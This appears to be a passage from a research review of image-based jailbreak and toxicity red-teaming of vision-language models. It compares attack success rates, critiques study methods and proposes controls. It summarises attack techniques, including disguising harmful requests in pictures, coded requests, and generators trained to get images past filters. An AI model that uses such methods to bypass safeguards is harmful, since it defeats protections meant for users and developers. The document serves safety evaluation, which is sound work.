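Structure should also help evaluators work out why a model failed. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) describes a text-only system that labels each cell of its grid with a strategy and a way of encoding the text. These labels make it much easier for defenders to group the failures and decide which to fix first than it would be with unlabelled prompts.

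HACA's labels are less useful for this because each test combines six strategies. Zhao and colleagues report a success rate for each strategy, ranging from 36% to 69% among the 17 common ones, but each rate covers every combination that included the strategy. A weak strategy can have a high rate because the planner usually paired it with strong ones or chose it for easier requests.

Rare strategies are even harder to judge. Six appeared between one and eight times and never succeeded. The average success rate per attempt was 52%, so two failures in a row are weak evidence against a strategy. Eight in a row would be unlikely by chance, but the planner may have tried unusual strategies only after the common ones failed on a difficult request. AutoRedTeamer's memory has the same problem, since the agent also decides which tests each attack gets.

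TreeTeaming uses one named strategy per test, which makes attribution easier if the test actually carries out that strategy. The checker is meant to reject tests that don't. In a sample of 200 tests, it passed 170 of the 173 that a human annotator judged faithful to the strategy, but also 15 of the 27 that the annotator judged unfaithful. Because most tests were faithful anyway, about 92% of those that passed had the right label.

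The checker also raises TreeTeaming's headline success rate on GPT-4o from 78.8% to 87.6%. Without the checker, the tests it would have rejected succeeded only 14.6% of the time, so it removes weak tests as well as mislabelled ones.

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues took one idea that recurred in the trees and added it to the existing pictures from FigStep. The success rate rose from 3.4% to 87.5% on GPT-4o and from 0% to 51.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding the idea to pictures from *MM-SafetyBench* had a similar effect. Because the rest of the attack was meant to stay the same, this is the most direct evidence of a single strategy's effect, and much better evidence than the success rate of a search that keeps changing several things at once.

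The image-editing model that made the change may also have altered other parts of the pictures. Running the pictures through the same editor without adding the idea would show whether those alterations affected the result. If the result holds, a single strategy works as well on GPT-4o as the whole tree of 15, and a developer who wants to fix that model could start with that strategy.

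## Does the image make the difference?

Testing with pictures takes more computation than testing with text alone, because software has to draw and process an image for every prompt. The extra work is worthwhile only if pictures bring out failures that the same text would not. In toxic continuation they usually do, although the red-teaming studies that measured the effect can't fully explain it. In tests of harmful compliance, the effect depends heavily on the model and the attack.

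### Toxic continuation with and without a picture

RedDiffuser and STARE both retrain an image generator to make the target's answers more toxic. For comparison, Wang and Ma and Mao and colleagues also ran their half-sentences as text alone and, on most models, with a plain picture from the untrained generator. These are the "Any" rates under Detoxify, in per cent, for models that are all now old:

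| Method and target | Text alone | Plain picture | Full method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RedDiffuser, LLaVA-1.5, training prompts | 58.01 | 55.72 | 68.70 |
| RedDiffuser, LLaVA-1.5, held-out prompts | 70.54 | 76.64 | 79.45 |
| RedDiffuser, Llama-3.2-Vision | 15.02 | – | 41.85 |
| RedDiffuser, Gemini-1.5-Flash | 76.23 | – | 81.33 |
| STARE, LLaVA-1.6 | 5.20 | 11.15 | 31.36 |
| STARE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.50 | 7.29 | 21.47 |
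| STARE, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.20 | 5.63 | 15.82 |
| STARE, GPT-5.4 | 1.80 | 4.82 | 13.64 |

For RedDiffuser, the last column gives the best of four trained generators. For STARE, it includes the effect of edited text.

On RedDiffuser's training prompts, adding a plain, unoptimised picture made no measurable difference. The number of toxic answers fell by three under Detoxify and rose by three under Perspective. On the held-out prompts, a plain picture added 6.1 points, or about three standard errors. RedDiffuser's total gain over text alone was 8.9 points, so about two thirds of it came from adding a plain picture. The share was similar under Perspective (5.6 of 9.3 points). The results on the two sets of prompts don't necessarily conflict, because the difference on the small training set has a standard error of about 6 points.

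In STARE's tests, a plain picture at least doubled the toxicity rate on all four models. The increase is about five standard errors on LLaVA-1.6 and nearly four on GPT-5.4. On a second set of half-sentences, *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, LLaVA-1.6's rate rose from 6.90% to 17.30%. Plain pictures account for 21% to 26% of STARE's total gain over text alone, a much smaller share than in RedDiffuser. Mao and colleagues didn't test the edited text without a picture, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gain requires one.

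RedDiffuser's images affected the two models not used in its training very differently. They nearly tripled Llama-3.2-Vision's toxicity rate but raised Gemini-1.5-Flash's by only 5 percentage points. Gemini already gave toxic continuations to most of the half-sentences when it saw only the text, so its rate had less room to rise.

Wang and Ma interpret both increases as failures found on LLaVA that transfer to other models. But they didn't test plain pictures on either model, so they can't separate the effect of RedDiffuser's pictures from the effect of any picture. All four trained generators reached between 41.0% and 41.9% on Llama, so the training settings hardly mattered there. If Llama reacts mainly to the presence of an image, pictures made without that training might have done nearly as well.

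### What a picture could be doing

A picture may add meaning that the text lacks, for example when an unfinished sentence about a neighbour comes with a hostile caricature of him. It may also weaken refusals that the model learned from text, whatever the picture shows. Or it may change the task, so that the model writes a caption or a story instead of just continuing the text, or copies more of a toxic unfinished sentence into its answer. Leaving out the picture can also change the task, as it did for CogVLM in the FigStep tests.

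Results with the plain pictures in these studies can't show whether the effect comes from adding an image or from the image's content, because the pictures relate to the half-sentences they accompany. For RedDiffuser, Gemini wrote descriptions that hinted at the harmful meaning of each half-sentence. For STARE, the generator drew each plain picture from the half-sentence itself.

STARE provides good evidence that the image's content matters. Even with the original text, the trained generator's pictures more than doubled LLaVA-1.6's toxicity rate compared with plain pictures. Both conditions include a picture, so neither the presence of an image nor a change of task can easily explain the difference.

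Weaker refusals explain little of the effect of STARE's plain pictures. LLaVA-1.6 refused only 2.5% of the prompts as text. Even if the pictures had turned every refusal into a toxic answer, the toxicity rate would have risen from 5.2% to only 7.7%. In fact, plain pictures made refusals more common:

| Model | Refused, text alone | Refused, plain picture | Refused, STARE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
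| LLaVA-1.6 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.1% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.4% | 10.2% | 5.8% |

Toxic answers and refusals both increased, so mild continuations must have become rarer. But safety training also makes a model's wording milder, and a picture could weaken that effect without reducing refusals. For Llama-3.2-Vision, weaker refusals are a more plausible explanation because its text-only toxicity rate was low for such difficult prompts. Wang and Ma don't report how often it refused.

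### What a blank image does to refusals

A blank image carries no meaning, so adding one to a request isolates the effect of having an image at all. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, using 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings.

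Using both kinds of request separates a model's ability to recognise harm from its general readiness to refuse. Zhang and colleagues measure this readiness as a threshold:

*c* = −½ · (*z*(H) + *z*(F))

H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function *z* converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A lower *c* means more refusals. On Qwen3-VL-2B, a blank image raised H from 90.1% to 96.8% and F from 40.0% to 74.1%, so *c* fell from about −0.52 to −1.25.

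The blank image clearly shifted the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. One version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 61.8% of the harmful requests as text but only 29.3% with a blank image. The refusal rate of MiMo-VL-7B, a newer model, fell from 93.9% to 69.6%. The standard version of Qwen3-VL-8B became stricter, while its reasoning version became looser by about the same amount.

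These results qualify the finding of Li, Zhang and colleagues that a blank image hardly changes refusals on recent models. Both studies found this on Qwen3-VL-32B, but it isn't true of recent models in general. Zhang and colleagues go further and call it incorrect to conclude that refusal depends primarily on the text. Their data don't support such a strong rejection, because a model's refusals can depend mostly on the text and still shift substantially when an image is present. In every setting, the gap in refusal between harmful and harmless text-only requests was larger than any change the blank image caused.

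In most settings, ordinary photographs shifted the threshold in the same direction as the blank image, and by almost as much. Changing the size or number of blank images never reversed a clear shift. In 11 of 15 settings, neutral text of the same length had a much smaller effect or the opposite effect, so the extra length explains few of the shifts.

Fine-tuning may determine whether an image weakens or strengthens a model's safeguards. Ye and colleagues note that developers often leave the vision encoder unchanged during fine-tuning, and that safety training erodes further when they retrain more of the model's weights. Safety training with images can have the opposite effect. When Zhang and colleagues tested a second version of LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuned on safety examples that include images, a blank image made it stricter. The model may have learned to respond more cautiously to any image.

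The image seems to affect the model's decision to refuse more than its understanding of the request. When the image came after the request, it couldn't change how the model processed the request's words, yet refusals still shifted. On one model, the researchers added the internal change an image causes to text-only requests, and refusals rose by 21 percentage points. Subtracting that change from requests with an image reduced refusals by 17 points.

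Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, argue similarly that VLMs recognise a harmful request but fail to refuse it when an image is present. They worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5 and other old models, and measured how far an image moves the model towards answering:

*s* = Δ**h** · **d**

Δ**h** is the change in the model's internal vector when the tester adds an image. The vector **d** has length 1 and points from the average refused request to the average successful attack. The component of Δ**h** along **d** was larger for successful attacks than for refused requests, but this is unsurprising because **d** is defined from the same two outcomes. Removing that component is a better test, and on LLaVA-1.5 it cut the attack success rate for harmful requests with generated pictures from 77.3% to 12.2%.

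Wei and colleagues also point out that many harmful answers contained safety warnings, which suggests that the model had detected the harm. This evidence is weaker because they identified warnings by searching for stock phrases such as "it is important to note", which also appear in harmless answers.

An image related to the request has an effect beyond that of a blank image. Wei and colleagues added different amounts of noise to harmful pictures, and attacks on LLaVA-1.5 succeeded more often as the pictures became clearer. For each request, they also ranked five pictures by how well each matched the text. The closest matches had the highest success rates, although the text was the same. On the requests from HADES, a blank image alone raised the success rate by 28 points, about the same increase as in the original HADES tests.

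### The same request as text and as pictures

Many image attacks both move part of the request into a picture and reword the text to refer to it. Wei and colleagues note that the new wording may then cause the failure. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* by disguising the same harmful requests in text and in pictures.

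They tried four kinds of disguise on six models, all since superseded. Each cell in the table below gives the attack success rate, in per cent, for the text version and then the picture version. A request counts as a success if any of several tries worked.

| Model | Coded request | Substituted object | Substituted word | Riddle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 / 40.9 | 8.1 / 4.1 | 8.1 / 12.9 | 39.6 / 13.8 |
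| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 / 97.5 | 58.8 / 52.0 | 58.8 / 32.8 | 67.9 / 52.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 / 8.2 | 16.9 / 11.5 | 16.9 / 14.4 | 24.5 / 13.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 / 86.2 | 29.5 / 35.6 | 29.5 / 51.5 | 51.6 / 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 / 87.4 | 39.0 / 41.1 | 39.0 / 58.1 | 62.3 / 38.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 / 14.5 | 19.0 / 45.6 | 19.0 / 48.6 | – / 6.3 |

The picture version succeeded more often in 11 of the 23 comparisons and less often in 12. The paper's abstract highlights coded requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, which have the largest gap in favour of pictures, one much too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.2's rise from 5.7% to 8.2% is a difference of only about four requests.

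Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text doesn't automatically carry over to pictures. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on coded requests and for Gemini 3.1 Pro on substitutions support this. But the text and picture versions don't always give the model the same information. For example, the two substitution attacks share a text version made of sentences, while their picture versions use scenes or printed words.

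Pictures can also fail because the model doesn't understand them. Riddles worked better as text than as pictures on all five models tested with both, and the judge models marked answers to picture riddles as misunderstandings more often. Azulay and colleagues warn that such failures may disappear as models get better at visual reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues ran a different comparison with HACA's text and image strategies, using the same 50 requests to GPT-5, now an old model, as in their test of its layers:

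| Strategies used | Attack success rate | Mean queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8% | – |
| Image only | 24% | 8.70 |
| Text only | 94% | 2.42 |
| Text and image | 100% | 1.90 |

The image-only condition left the harmful request in plain text, so the 24% doesn't measure how well harmful content works when hidden in a picture. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a guardrail around GPT-5 filtered out many of the requests in this condition. The gain over the 8% for plain requests may not come from the pictures, since the image-only condition allowed up to ten tries and the plain requests probably only one.

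Adding image strategies to the text strategies raised the number of successes from 47 to 50. This is weak evidence that the images helped, since McNemar's test gives a *p*-value of 0.25 even if every request that succeeded with text strategies alone also succeeded with both kinds. The lower query count adds little evidence. If the three failures used all ten queries, the 47 successes with text strategies alone took an average of 1.94 queries, almost the same as the 1.90 with both kinds.

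A text-only test would therefore have found nearly all of HACA's successes on GPT-5, but would have badly underestimated Claude Haiku 4.5's weakness to coded requests. Testers can't tell in advance which result a new model will give, so they have good reason to run both the text-only and image versions.

### Controls for a sound comparison

A study that wants to show why pictures matter should run the same prompts under several conditions, with the same scorer and number of tries:

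| Condition | What it helps to measure |
| --- | --- |
| Text alone | The model's toxicity without an image |
| Text with neutral filler | The effect of a longer input |
| Blank image | The effect of having any image |
| Picture made for another prompt | The effect of unrelated content |
| Plain picture made for this prompt | The effect of related content |
| Optimised picture | The gain from search or training |
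| Written description of the picture | Whether the content has to arrive as an image |

The prompt should stay the same throughout, apart from the added filler or description. If a method edits the prompt, as STARE does, the study should also test the edited prompt without a picture. Neither RedDiffuser nor STARE includes the tests with the blank image, the mismatched picture or the written description. The mismatched picture would be especially easy to test, because researchers could swap the pictures they already have between prompts.

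Researchers should also report refusals and misunderstandings separately from mild answers, and remove any copied half-sentence before scoring.

Detecting small gains requires large samples. With toxicity rates near 75% and separate prompts for each condition, a difference of 2 percentage points would reach two standard errors only with about 3,750 prompts per condition. Running every condition on the same prompts can reduce this number.

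Mao and colleagues already define a suitable paired measure, the toxicity score for a text with a picture minus the score for the same text alone. They use it only to study the image generator's denoising steps. Averaging it over all the test prompts, separately for each kind of picture, would show how much toxicity that kind of picture adds.

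## Do the newer pipelines find more than earlier jailbreaks, and how do current models fare?

In tests of harmful compliance, the newer pipelines succeed far more often on recent models than the image jailbreaks of 2023 and 2024 did. How much better they are is uncertain, because they usually get more attempts and their developers usually run the comparison. For toxic continuation, the main studies never tested the older and newer attacks on the same unfinished sentences.

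### Seven methods on the same 350 requests

Zhao and colleagues compared HACA, their own system, with five earlier attacks and with the unmodified requests. They took 50 requests from each of seven SafeBench categories. The five target models are all now old. These are the attack success rates in per cent:

| Method | Tries allowed | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL-3.5 | VLGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
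| Plain request | Not stated | 33.43 | 16.00 | 30.00 | 14.57 | 7.71 |
| FigStep | Not stated | 83.14 | 31.71 | 7.71 | 20.00 | 5.71 |
| *MM-SafetyBench* images | Not stated | 42.00 | 3.71 | 6.00 | 11.14 | 2.57 |
| SI-Attack | 10 | 29.14 | 21.43 | 9.14 | 42.29 | 15.71 |
| HADES | 10 | 78.57 | 67.14 | 45.71 | 56.57 | 34.43 |
| IDEATOR | 10 | 90.29 | 81.43 | 61.43 | 74.57 | 64.57 |
| HACA | 10 | 99.71 | 99.14 | 83.14 | 97.71 | 97.71 |

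How much the newer pipelines improve on earlier jailbreaks depends heavily on the target model. On LLaVA-1.6, FigStep already succeeded on 83% of requests, which left HACA little room to do better. On GPT-5, FigStep succeeded on 20 of the 350 requests, while plain requests succeeded on 27, so putting the request into a picture didn't help. In the table from PBI-Attack, FigStep was also much less effective on commercial models than on open ones.

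On hate speech, GPT-5 complied with none of the 50 plain requests. FigStep succeeded on one, HADES on 24, IDEATOR on 33 and HACA on 47. The success of plain requests varied greatly by category, and 19 of the 27 successes were requests for pornography.

VLGuard is LLaVA-1.5-7B after safety fine-tuning. The older image attacks had success rates of 6% to 8% on it, compared with 30% for plain requests. The fine-tuning apparently taught the model to refuse the kinds of pictures these attacks use, but left it fairly willing to answer the same requests when typed. HACA's 83.14% success rate suggests that this training carried over poorly to less familiar attacks, although part of that rate may come from HACA's ten tries.

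### How much of HACA's lead comes from extra tries?

Zhao and colleagues state a limit of ten queries for the four methods that search, and none for FigStep, which appears to have had one. If each FigStep attempt on GPT-5 had an independent 5.71% chance of success, ten attempts would give:

1 − (1 − 0.0571)¹⁰ ≈ 44%

This is an upper limit, because it assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed. FigStep's success rate on GPT-5 ranged from 0% for physical harm to 20% for pornography. Applying the formula to each category separately and averaging the results gives about 35%. Differences between requests within a category would lower that figure further.

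The same calculation for plain requests gives about 31%, close to the 34.43% that HADES achieved with ten queries. Much of HADES's apparent advantage on GPT-5 could therefore come from repetition. Repetition can't explain HACA's result on GPT-5, which is almost three times the estimate for repeated FigStep.

On VLGuard, repetition could explain much more of HACA's success. Plain requests repeated ten times could reach as much as 79%, compared with HACA's 83.14%. The exception is hate speech, where VLGuard complied with none of the plain requests but HACA succeeded on 32 of 50, so HACA clearly found failures that plain requests missed.

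The comparison with IDEATOR is fairer because both systems were allowed ten queries. HACA leads by 33 points on GPT-5, or about 12 standard errors, and its reported mean is 1.90 queries against IDEATOR's 3.82. IDEATOR's mean can't count its 124 failures at ten queries each, because they alone would contribute 3.5 to the mean, leaving less than one query for each success. If both means cover only successes, the means over all requests would be about 2.1 for HACA and 6.0 for IDEATOR, a wider gap than the paper reports.

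The two systems used different attacker models, however. IDEATOR used GPT-4.1, which may have refused to write some of the attacks, unlike the more permissive attackers in IDEATOR's original tests. HACA used a DeepSeek model to write its text. Testing both systems with the same attacker would show how much of the 33 points comes from HACA's strategies.

Zhao and colleagues also had more reason to tune HACA than to tune its rivals. They tested its design on 50 of the 350 requests in the main comparison, so some choices may suit this test set particularly well. They list TreeTeaming, the closest rival in design, among their baselines, but their results table omits it. TreeTeaming's own tests used none of these five models, so its published results can't replace the missing comparison.

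### Problems with the judge and the baselines

GPT-4.1 was the judge both for stopping each search and for counting successes, so its false positives could inflate the success rates. HACA averaged about two queries, so a judge that wrongly flagged 2% of answers would add only about four percentage points. A judge that consistently overrates disguised answers would be a bigger problem, because it would make the same mistake on the first query.

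One GPT-5 answer that Zhao and colleagues use to illustrate HACA shows how this could happen. It gives ordinary logistics advice about tamper-evident seals, temperature control and labelling standards for a cargo whose real nature the prompt had disguised. The judge compares the answer with the original harmful request, so it can classify advice that any shipping company might publish as harmful. GPT-5 did fail to recognise the criminal purpose, but its answer gives a criminal very little help. HACA's 97.71% doesn't separate such answers from usable instructions.

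For each category, the table gives the mean grade out of 5 and the success rate, which is the share of answers graded 4 or more. Strangely, in the HADES and IDEATOR rows for the other four models, results with the same mean grade always have the same success rate when that mean is 4.14 or lower. A mean of 3.54, for example, appears four times, across both methods and all four models, each time with a rate of 68%. Fourteen different mean grades repeat in this way.

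The mean and the rate summarize the same 50 grades in different ways, so they should vary somewhat independently. In HACA's own rows, a mean of 4.80 appears with rates of 94%, 98% and 100%. The baseline figures on these four models may therefore not be direct counts, and they deserve less weight until someone reruns the tests. The GPT-5 rows don't follow the pattern, but HADES has a rate of 55% in one category, which is impossible with 50 requests, so some answers may have been missing.

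### A common test bench

Wang and colleagues built OpenRT to run many attacks through the same software. They report VLM results for 35 of its 37 attacks, nine of which use images. The harmful requests come from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and GPT-4o-mini grades the answers from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counts as a success, which is a stricter rule than HACA's.

The ten VLMs, all now old, had these average attack success rates over the 35 attacks:

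| Model | Average rate |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 36.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.6% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.8% |

Across these models and ten that take only text, the average was 49.14%.

An average like this depends on which attacks are included, so adding ten obsolete ones would make every model look safer. If each model were instead scored by the success rate of the most effective attack against it, nine of the ten would score 99% or 100%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the safest on average, would score 75%. That 75% came from MML, an image attack that succeeded on only 4.5% of requests to GPT-5.2, the next safest model on average.

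The attacks themselves vary at least as much. These are their success rates on four of the models, with the mean over all ten, in per cent:

| Attack | Input | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Mean of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EvoSynth | Text | 100 | 99 | 74 | 100 | 97 |
| X-Teaming | Text | 95.5 | 75.5 | 47.5 | 86.5 | 85 |
| IDEATOR | Image | 73 | 31.5 | 17 | 80 | 77 |
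| MML | Image | 68 | 4.5 | 75 | 40.5 | 72 |
| JOOD | Image | 62.5 | 65 | 38 | 56 | 57 |
| SI-Attack | Image | 45 | 3 | 14 | 37 | 45 |
| HADES | Image | 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 17 |
| FigStep | Image | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 13 |
| *MM-SafetyBench* images | Image | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | 11 |

IDEATOR was the best image attack on average, but four text-only attacks beat it. The strongest of these, EvoSynth, uses several language-model agents to write attack programs and improve them over many rounds. The nine image attacks succeeded 39% of the time and the 26 text attacks 45%. Wang and colleagues' averages therefore don't show that models are generally more vulnerable to images than to text, though their claim that images often get around safeguards designed for text is true of particular attacks, such as MML on Claude Haiku 4.5.

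A new model version can improve unevenly. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, IDEATOR's success rate fell from 73% to 31.5% and SI-Attack's from 45% to 3%, but JOOD's barely changed, and that of Mousetrap, a text attack, rose from 71% to 97.5%. A tester who reused only the image attacks that worked best on GPT-5.1 would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was much safer, which is true only for some attacks.

### Does OpenRT confirm the developers' figures?

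OpenRT supports the broad claim that adaptive systems now beat fixed image attacks. In 2023, FigStep reported a success rate of 82.5% on open models, counting the best of five tries. In OpenRT, its success rate was at most 42.5% on any model, and 2% or less on the two GPT models and Claude. The original figure may still have been right, since the later models had gone through years of further safety work.

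IDEATOR holds up better. It succeeded on 94% of requests to MiniGPT-4 in its original test, and on 90% to 96% of requests to six of the ten models in OpenRT. But OpenRT shares several authors with both IDEATOR, the top image attack in its tests, and EvoSynth, the top text attack, so it isn't an independent check on either.

OpenRT's results differ most clearly from Zhao and colleagues' table on HADES. In the table, HADES scores 34.43% on GPT-5, second only to IDEATOR among the older methods, while in OpenRT it scores 1% on GPT-5.1 and 0% on GPT-5.2. OpenRT's stricter grading may explain some of the gap, but IDEATOR still reached 73% on GPT-5.1 under the same grading. The two teams may have implemented HADES differently or given it different numbers of tries.

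OpenRT doesn't include HACA, TreeTeaming or ARMs, so it can't settle whether HACA's reported rates are right. It also doesn't hold the number of model calls or tokens equal across attacks. Against GPT-5.2, GPTFuzzer made 9,705 model calls and used 9.4 million tokens, while some attacks used fewer than 200,000 tokens. But more calls don't guarantee success, as GPTFuzzer succeeded on only 11% of requests, and AutoDAN, which made 9,406 calls, succeeded on 2%.

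### Why rates from different papers can't be ranked

Published toxicity rates depend heavily on the test, even without an attack. With text alone on LLaVA, RedDiffuser reports an "Any" rate of 58.01% and STARE reports 5.20%, though both score with Detoxify at a threshold of 0.5. RedDiffuser's unattacked baseline is almost twice the 31.36% that STARE reports for its full method, so the published rates can't be used to rank the two methods.

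Most of the gap probably comes from RedDiffuser's deliberately difficult half-sentence prompts. The choice among these prompts also matters, since the text-only rate was about 12.5 points higher on the held-out set than on the training set.

RedDiffuser and STARE also use different versions of LLaVA and different instructions to the model, and they may score answers differently. In RedDiffuser's text-only test, Detoxify's toxicity attribute accounts for all or nearly all of the "Any" rate. In STARE's text-only test, it accounts for only 3.10 of the 5.20 points, and more answers count as obscene than as toxic. The two studies may have used different versions of the classifier or processed its output differently.

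Subtracting the baseline doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking then depends on how one measures the gain:

| Measure | RedDiffuser, held-out prompts | STARE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate with text alone | 70.54% | 5.20% |
| Rate with the best version of the method | 79.45% | 31.36% |
| Gain in percentage points | 8.9 | 26.2 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| Net share of mild answers that became toxic | 30% | 28% |

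RedDiffuser has the higher final rate of toxic answers, STARE has by far the larger gain in percentage points, and the two turned about the same share of mild answers toxic. That share accounts for the different starting rates, but not for how easily each set of mild answers could become toxic. A fair ranking would require running both methods on the same prompts and model.

The same problem prevents a comparison with the older gradient-based images. Relative to an ordinary picture, Qi and colleagues' strongest image turned a net half of MiniGPT-4's mild continuations toxic. STARE's figure, also measured against an ordinary picture, is 23%. This doesn't show that the older attack was better, because it had white-box access to a weaker model and its results were scored by Perspective. But the figures give no basis for claiming that the newer pipelines find more toxicity. Mao and colleagues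 compared STARE with attacks designed for image generators, and Wang and Ma compared RedDiffuser with simpler versions of itself. Neither study included earlier VLM jailbreaks as baselines.

A filter in front of the model can change the rate too. In one experiment, Wang and Ma placed two image filters before LLaVA-1.5, so that a blocked picture produced no answer. They then trained a version of RedDiffuser that earned a reward for toxicity only if its picture passed both filters:

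| Picture generator | Pictures that passed | Toxic answers, share of all prompts | Toxic answers, share of passed pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 49.96% | 37.45% | 75% |
| RedDiffuser | 54.13% | 38.28% | 71% |
| RedDiffuser, trained with the filters | 94.50% | 69.39% | 73% |

The toxicity rate nearly doubled, but the last column, calculated from the other two, hardly changed. The trained generator got more pictures past the filter without making LLaVA's answers more toxic. An outside tester of a commercial service sees only the rate over all prompts, and could easily mistake getting past a filter more often for a weakness in the model.

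Tests of harmful compliance vary just as widely. *ARMS* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate above 90% on Claude 4 Sonnet, now an old model, in three of its six evaluations. Its agent can use 17 attacks and keeps a record of which ones worked for each type of risk. Of the six evaluations, three use public sets of harmful requests. For the other three, a language model writes the requests from risk definitions based on EU, financial and security rules, and the judge grades the answers against those definitions.

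These results cannot be ranked against HACA's 97.71% on GPT-5, because the targets, requests and judges all differ. The size of the ARMs lead is also easy to misread, because the abstract gives an average improvement of 52.1% while the introduction gives 52.1 percentage points over X-Teaming. From a hypothetical baseline of 40%, the first would mean a rate of about 61% and the second about 92%.

### What developers report about image inputs

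Developers' pre-release tests cover newer models than most academic studies do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports the share of responses classed as safe in a test with disallowed requests that combine text and images. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

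The hate result bears most directly on toxicity. A drop that isn't statistically significant may be noise or a real change that the test was too small to detect. A confidence interval for the difference would show how large a decline the data can rule out. The test covers only disallowed requests, not toxic continuation.

OpenAI tests resistance to jailbreaks separately, and doesn't describe those tests as using images. One test uses a fixed set of attacks that attacker models wrote against earlier GPT models. OpenAI notes that the older models should therefore do worse on it. This makes GPT-6 Astra's improvement look larger than it would on attacks that favour neither version. To check whether the improvement generalises, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker whose output it had not used in training.

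A second test uses attackers that adapt over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts, so its pass rate is 1 minus the best-of-*n* attack success rate. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models on this test. The test is more informative than the fixed set because its attackers were quite different from those used in training.

OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests without the extra classifiers that protect its products, so its rates aren't directly comparable with those of outside testers who use the commercial service. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores across its system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time.

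Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released earlier in 2026, gave harmless responses to single-turn harmful requests at a high rate and seldom refused harmless requests compared with other recent models. The refusal rate matters because a model can score well on harmful requests by refusing too much. But neither result measures how Claude continues a toxic sentence when it is also given an image. In its model card for the older Gemini 3 Flash, Google DeepMind gave only the change in image-to-text safety between versions.

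The continuation studies (RedDiffuser, STARE, and Erol and colleagues' tests) do not cover the late-2026 models. They include no Claude model, and the newest Google model they test is Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newest OpenAI model is GPT-5.4, on which STARE's transferred prompts had a toxicity rate of 13.64%. None of the studies measures GPT-6 Astra's toxicity rate.

Testing a newer model would not require training another generator. Mao and colleagues have published their code, and they have already used pairs made against LLaVA-1.6, unchanged, on other models. Running their 1,000 test prompts with text alone, with a plain picture and with STARE would take 3,000 queries. This test might miss weaknesses specific to the new model, but it would provide a text-only baseline and a rate that can be compared with GPT-5.4's.
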